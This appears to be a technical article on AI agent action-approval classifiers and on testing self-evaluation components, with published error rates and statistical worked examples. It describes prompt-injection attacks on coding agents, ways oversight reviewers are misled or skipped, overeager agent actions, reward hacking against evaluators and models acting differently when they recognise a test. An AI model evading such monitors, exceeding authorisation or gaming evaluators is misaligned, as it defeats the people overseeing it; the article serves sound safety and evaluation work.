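Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user in deciding whether an action may go ahead. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the article appeared. Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without the classifier's approval, but it needs approval for most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

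The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent has written, so that the agent's arguments that an action is safe can't influence the classifier. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file could contain text designed to manipulate the classifier. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

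Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier. The classifier let through the fewest dangerous actions when it was given the agent's actions alone, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go further than the user has authorised. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing.

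The check has two stages. The first returns a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second examines the same material with written reasoning. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the stored computation from the first. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions let through (52 real cases) | Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic cases) |
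|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the rates for real actions apply, the second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks for every 10,000 actions but lets through about one more dangerous action. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the dangerous action deletes a scratch file, but not if it deletes a customer database. The 17% rate also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

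In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misread what the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

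Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate did not.

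The same article gives evidence that context about the environment helps. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Ordinary software can look up these facts, so the agent can't slant them in its own favour as it can with its messages.

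Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside stress test, in which auto mode let through 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios about managing software infrastructure. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But some of the risky changes were file edits that never went to the classifier, so even a more accurate classifier would not have stopped them.

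### Approval checks in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second Codex agent that reviews any request to act outside the sandbox. They separate the two roles because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval rule as another obstacle.

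According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a shortened record that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. This reviewer could check where the job number came from, but it also reads more text that could mislead it.

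Of a typical 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. The 99% approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in the main attack categories.

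Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, since their testers found ways to mislead it. A model hiding its aims could also write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

These figures can't show which developer chose the better context, because the tests used different cases. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack both agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The Codex result is better evidence about a reviewer's value, because the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without Auto-review. OpenAI has since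 released a new version.

### Choosing by kind of task

For answers that take little compute to produce and are easy to correct, such as replies to trivia questions, a confidence score in the same reply is often good enough. It uses less compute than a separate check, but is somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The designer should set the cut-off using answers the model has rated in that same format.

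A later turn in the same conversation is a good place to ask the model about the work itself, such as which instruction it skipped or which file it never opened, because a fresh reader may have no way of knowing. The designer can treat an admission as a reason to investigate, but should give less weight to a claim that all went well, since self-attribution bias makes models more likely to judge their own work favorably.

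A model should review a finished patch in a fresh context, with the bug description, any constraints the user set and access to the surrounding code. The extra reading usually takes little work compared with writing the patch. A specially trained reviewer may be worthwhile when many patches need review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's own reviewer, reports that the reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code and raises fewer false objections than the base GPT-5 model. Even experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether its comments were right on code they didn't maintain.

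An action that the system can't undo needs a separate reviewer before it runs. The reviewer should have the user's own words, the exact action and facts about the environment that don't come from the agent. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the action.

The judge between a model's work and a person's should be a different model, preferably from another family, or a person who doesn't know who made which. Giving the same model a fresh context isn't enough, because it could still, for example, choose its own crowded chart over the person's.

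## How to test a self-evaluation component

Moving a check to a fresh context removes one source of error, but the developer still has to measure what remains. A test takes six steps:

1. Decide what the verdict will control, what a released fault and an unnecessary rejection each cost, and how high an error rate the system can tolerate.
2. Collect outputs that the system itself has produced on the kind of work it will do.
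3. Find out which outputs are right from an external anchor, such as a test suite, a proof checker or expert review.
4. Add outputs with planted faults of known kinds, and keep their results separate.
5. Run the evaluator exactly as the finished system will run it, with the same prompt, context, tools and cut-off.
6. Compare it, on the same outputs, with accepting everything, with the generator's likelihood, and with another model that reads the same text.

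Testing a self-evaluator on outputs from another source can overstate how well it judges its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared six models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after accounting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

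An evaluator should be tested exactly as deployed, including details that look trivial, such as the order of fields in its reply. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The reply format put the verdict before the reason. For three of the weaker models, putting the reason first raised accuracy by eight points on average. In 15 replies in the original order, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. A developer who reorders the fields should therefore repeat the test.

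The cut-off should be chosen on outputs outside the test set, because one tuned to the test set will look better there than in use. Phalod compared the self-check with average likelihood by resampling the questions 2,000 times and putting an interval around the difference in AUROC, which is more informative than two separate scores. If another model judges the outputs equally well from the same text, the developer can choose between it and the self-check based on cost and how many errors each shares with the generator.

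### An example with 500 outputs

Suppose a coding agent writes 500 patches, and tests and engineers find faults in 100 of them. The evaluator returns these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working patches | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Faulty patches | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 382 | 118 | 500 |

The false acceptance rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%. Of the 382 released patches, 12 are faulty, or 3.1%. With a penalty of 10 for each faulty patch released and 1 for each patch rejected, the total penalty is 238. It would be 1,000 if every patch were accepted, 500 if every patch were rejected, and about 880 if 118 patches were rejected at random.

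The 12% miss rate is an estimate from 12 misses in 100 faults, and its exact 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. If the true rate were 20.0%, a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer misses 2.5% of the time. If it were 6.4%, 12 or more misses would be equally rare. Because the interval includes 10%, this result would not settle whether the evaluator meets a 10% limit set before the test.

A perfect result leaves doubt too. If an evaluator misses a share $m$ of faults, it catches all of $n$ independent faults with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

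$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an evaluator catches all 100 faults in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 2.95%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 faults with no misses, or 473 with one miss. In Mahmud's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of 114 faulty modules, which is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 2.6%. It also rejected 13% of the correct modules.

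The formula assumes that the faults are independent, but five patches that fail for the same reason are closer to one trial than to five. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks an answer into steps and accepts it only if model judges approve them all. On science questions, 92 of its 105 accepted answers were right, but the 105 came from repeated runs on just 47 questions. Allowing for the repeats, the 95% interval was 78% to 96%. Treating the answers as independent would have narrowed it to about 80% to 93%.

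Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, built a table like the one above for ten agents that work through a command line. They found the first complete solution in each run, replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the benchmark's official checker. They used the first solution because the agent may have repaired the faults its check caught by the end of the run. On average, the agents' own checks passed 90% of the right solutions and caught 61% of the wrong ones, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. These figures imply that about three in ten first solutions were right. If eight in ten had been right, the same checks would have produced passes that were right about 90% of the time.

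### When the labels are wrong

An external anchor can be wrong about particular outputs. Mahmud found six modules whose logic was sound but which failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, most models seemed especially poor at catching one generator's bugs, missing 30% to 50% of them, but three of the six modules caused that entire effect.

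Rechecking only the apparent misses would bias the result in the evaluator's favour, because it can remove errors wrongly counted against the evaluator but can't find faults that the tests also missed. In the example, suppose that 8 of the 400 "working" patches are really faulty and the evaluator accepted all of them. The false acceptance rate is then 20 out of 108, or 18.5%, instead of 12%. A developer should therefore also have someone recheck a random sample of the accepted patches that passed their tests.

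Incomplete labels can make the false alarm count too high. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, with 109 known errors in all. Both methods they compared still missed about 40% of those errors after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Both also raised several other objections per paper. The scoring counts these as false alarms, but some may be real errors that the papers' authors never mentioned.

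An output may have no usable label if experts disagree about it. Barkallah and colleagues built a second benchmark from 39 AI-written solutions to research problems, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. They dropped one system's solutions, which each had many errors, and kept only those of the rest on which all the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, three of them correct. Even if an evaluator accepted all three, its true false rejection rate could be as high as 63%. Dropping disputed proofs also removes cases that are likely to be hard for an evaluator. A developer can instead keep these proofs, report the results on them separately, and compare how often the evaluator agrees with each expert to how often the experts agree with one another.

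Model judges are a doubtful substitute for experts, even if they usually agree with each other. Gupta and colleagues had open models audit the 105 accepted arguments, and the models approved about 89% to 94% of them. Two auditors that each approved 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was close to zero for both pairs of open models and 0.57 for a pair of proprietary models on a smaller set. Kappa is pushed down when approvals far outnumber rejections, but the open models agreed so little beyond chance that their agreement gives no reason to trust their labels.

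### Planted faults

A good generator produces few faults of its own. If 2% of its patches are faulty, a developer needs about 15,000 patches to collect 299 faults. Planting faults is much quicker and lets the developer choose which kinds to include.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, and each copy usually had one error in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one in the general content. Each kind of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. They also used an unaltered copy to measure false alarms. Because a published paper may contain real errors, they counted an objection to this copy as false only after a further check.

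The design shows which kinds of faults a reviewer tends to miss. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors but only 22% of the citation errors. A developer who saw only its overall detection rate of 60.5% might trust it to check citations.

Detection rates measured on planted faults often overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. For 42 of Mahmud's circuits, there was both a real bug written by a language model and a planted one that changed a single operator. The twelve models that reviewed them missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). These are far from 504 independent trials, because all twelve models reviewed the same 42 circuits, but ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than planted ones.

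Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible token, while a real bug is in code that a model generated to look right. When a model evaluates its own output, a planted fault may also conflict with what the model would have written, as the planted arithmetic errors probably did for reasoning models.

Planted errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones in a test, even when they take the same form. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used planted errors that included nearly all the mistakes the models made themselves, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct those mistakes. That result concerns training, but it is a reason not to treat planted and natural errors as interchangeable in tests. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models of planning problems, keeps clean, planted and natural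 sets separate. Missing a planted error reveals a real weakness in an evaluator, but an evaluator that catches one may still miss a natural error of the same kind.

### What a single figure can hide

Accuracy looks high when most outputs are right. In the 500-patch example the evaluator's accuracy is 91.6%, but accepting every patch would score 80%.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages the share of right steps a model accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches, so a model can't score well just by accepting everything. The benchmark contains 1,860 steps from 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, which took experts more than 500 hours to label. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Its plain accuracy would be about 63%, but its balanced average is 56%, barely above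 the 50% it would get by accepting every step.

AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but a system uses only one. Suppose two evaluators rank the 500 patches. The first ranks 5 faulty patches above every working one and the other 95 below them all. The second ranks 10 faulty patches exactly in the middle of the working ones and the other 90 at the bottom. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but if the system releases only the top 200 patches, the first evaluator lets through 5 faulty patches and the second lets through none. The developer should therefore measure errors at the cut-off the system will use. If that cut-off is strict, the test may need many more outputs.

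Average calibration can hide opposite errors. Suppose an evaluator scores 500 patches, half of which edit help pages and half of which change payment code. If 240 of the 250 help-page patches work and 160 of the 250 payment patches work, an evaluator that gives every patch an 80% chance of working is perfectly calibrated overall. But its score is 16 percentage points too low for help pages and 16 points too high for payment code, where a fault does more harm.

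The test should also score the part of a reply that the system acts on. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on recommendation requests based on a false premise. In 27% of the replies where the reasoning identified the false premise, the final answer didn't mention it. *MMPCBench* (2026), a similar benchmark with images, found that models raised no objection to about two-thirds of flawed inputs. Both benchmarks measure whether a model objects without being asked, so a model that does badly on them might do better when prompted for a critique.

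### New domains and harder tasks

An evaluator can be too lenient in one domain and too strict in another. GPT-4.1 accepted most of the wrong mathematical steps in *Hard2Verify*, but in Mahmud's test it missed only 1.8% of faulty circuits and rejected 59% of correct ones. If a developer raised the cut-off for acceptance to suit mathematics and also applied it to circuits, the evaluator would reject even more correct circuits.

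The share of errors a model finds can also vary between sets of papers. Given detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers and nearly 60% of those in machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine learning literature better. Part of the difference may also come from how the errors were made, since a Claude model planted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model planted the machine learning ones.

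An evaluator that does well on ordinary problems can do poorly on harder ones. A specialised 72-billion-parameter verifier from the Qwen family scored 78.3 on an older benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Results also depend on the generator. Three frontier models all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than mistakes by the two stronger generators, so the developer should repeat the test after upgrading the generator.

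### After the evaluator has served as a reward

Training a generator against an evaluator makes the evaluator's earlier test results out of date, because the generator can learn which faults the evaluator accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this with medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met in one version of the training, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in another. Three frontier models not used in the training checked the results.

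Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. During training, the researchers looked only at criteria that the evaluator had begun to credit since the last checkpoint, and the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. An average over all accepted criteria would make the change harder to see, because it would include many that the model already met.

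The stronger evaluator did not make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges who compared answers without using the list of criteria preferred the model as it was before training. A test that uses the training criteria would not detect this.

Evaluator errors differ in how much they damage training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a false reward for the word "python" drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while a false reward for opening with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. When the false reward came only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used an exact checker to score 96 held-out cases. With one degraded verifier, the reported reward reached 0.940 as the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language model as judge, the true score rose to 0.865. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that training can tolerate many evaluator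 errors, but its reference judges are also language models and may share biases with the evaluators used in training. Because the effect of an evaluator error is hard to predict, the developer needs fresh outputs from the trained generator and an anchor that training never used.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may judge more strictly during the test than in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on how much recognition matters. Models can often tell when researchers are testing them, and one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. But reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have had little effect on their behaviour.

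Searching a model's reasoning for statements that it is being evaluated will miss some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add notes about data types to its code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The model sometimes adds them without mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning.

A developer can make the evaluator less likely to recognize a test by drawing cases from the system's own logs and keeping their format unchanged. Crude planted faults may reveal that it is a test. The developer can also compare the test results with results from live use. In the 500-patch example, the evaluator accepted 76% of patches, and 3.1% of those were faulty. If an audit of patches accepted in live use finds that 8% are faulty, then the work has changed, the labels were wrong, or the evaluator behaved differently in the test.

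### Testing the whole system at equal cost

An evaluator can pass all these tests and still be a poor use of computing power. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between an agent's first complete solution and its final one. But the agents took extra steps to check and repair their solutions, and the study doesn't show what they could have achieved by using those steps another way.

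*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares the accuracy of seven methods, including Self-Refine, with that of a majority vote on mathematics problems. In each comparison, the vote used as many tokens as the method generated, including any critiques. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten comparisons, but in only two after a correction for the number of comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, the method was less accurate than the vote.

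The gap depended on model size and on how the system used the verdict. At 1.5 billion parameters, having the model pick the best of eight answers did 8 to 11 points worse than a vote among the same eight. At 7 billion, picking did only one or two points worse, but rewriting answers still did 4 to 10 points worse. These models are small and old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Verifiers that write out their reasoning can also take a lot of compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that, with Llama-3.1-8B, such a verifier needed eight times the compute to match majority voting and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. A trained verifier can be more efficient if it decides when to stop generating answers. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the system wrote two answers and generated more only if the verifier rejected both. With a 32-billion-parameter generator,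 it reached 77% on a set of competition problems using three-quarters of the tokens that voting used.

When a system can withhold answers, testers should compare it with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute and answers the same share of questions. Gupta and colleagues' checking system used about as many output tokens per question as eight ordinary attempts. It answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right. A vote among eight attempts, which gave an answer only when enough of them agreed, also answered 35% and got 82.9% right. The difference of 4.8 points had a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which was better.

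The developer should also log how often the check runs and why it rejects. In a diagnostic run of Gupta and colleagues' system, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge, because an earlier stage failed to turn the answer into steps the judges could read. Without a log, these failures look like careful rejections. Mirzaei, by contrast, found that the smallest model using Reflexion, a method that retries when the model judges its answer wrong, judged every answer correct and so never retried.

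A majority vote may not be possible for patches, but the developer can compare the evaluator with longer reasoning, a second attempt or a larger test suite. The budget should include people's time. In the 500-patch example, reviewing the 118 rejections at an hour each takes 118 hours and catches 88 faults that would each have taken ten hours to deal with. For a fair comparison, the alternative should also get those 118 hours, perhaps for writing better tests.
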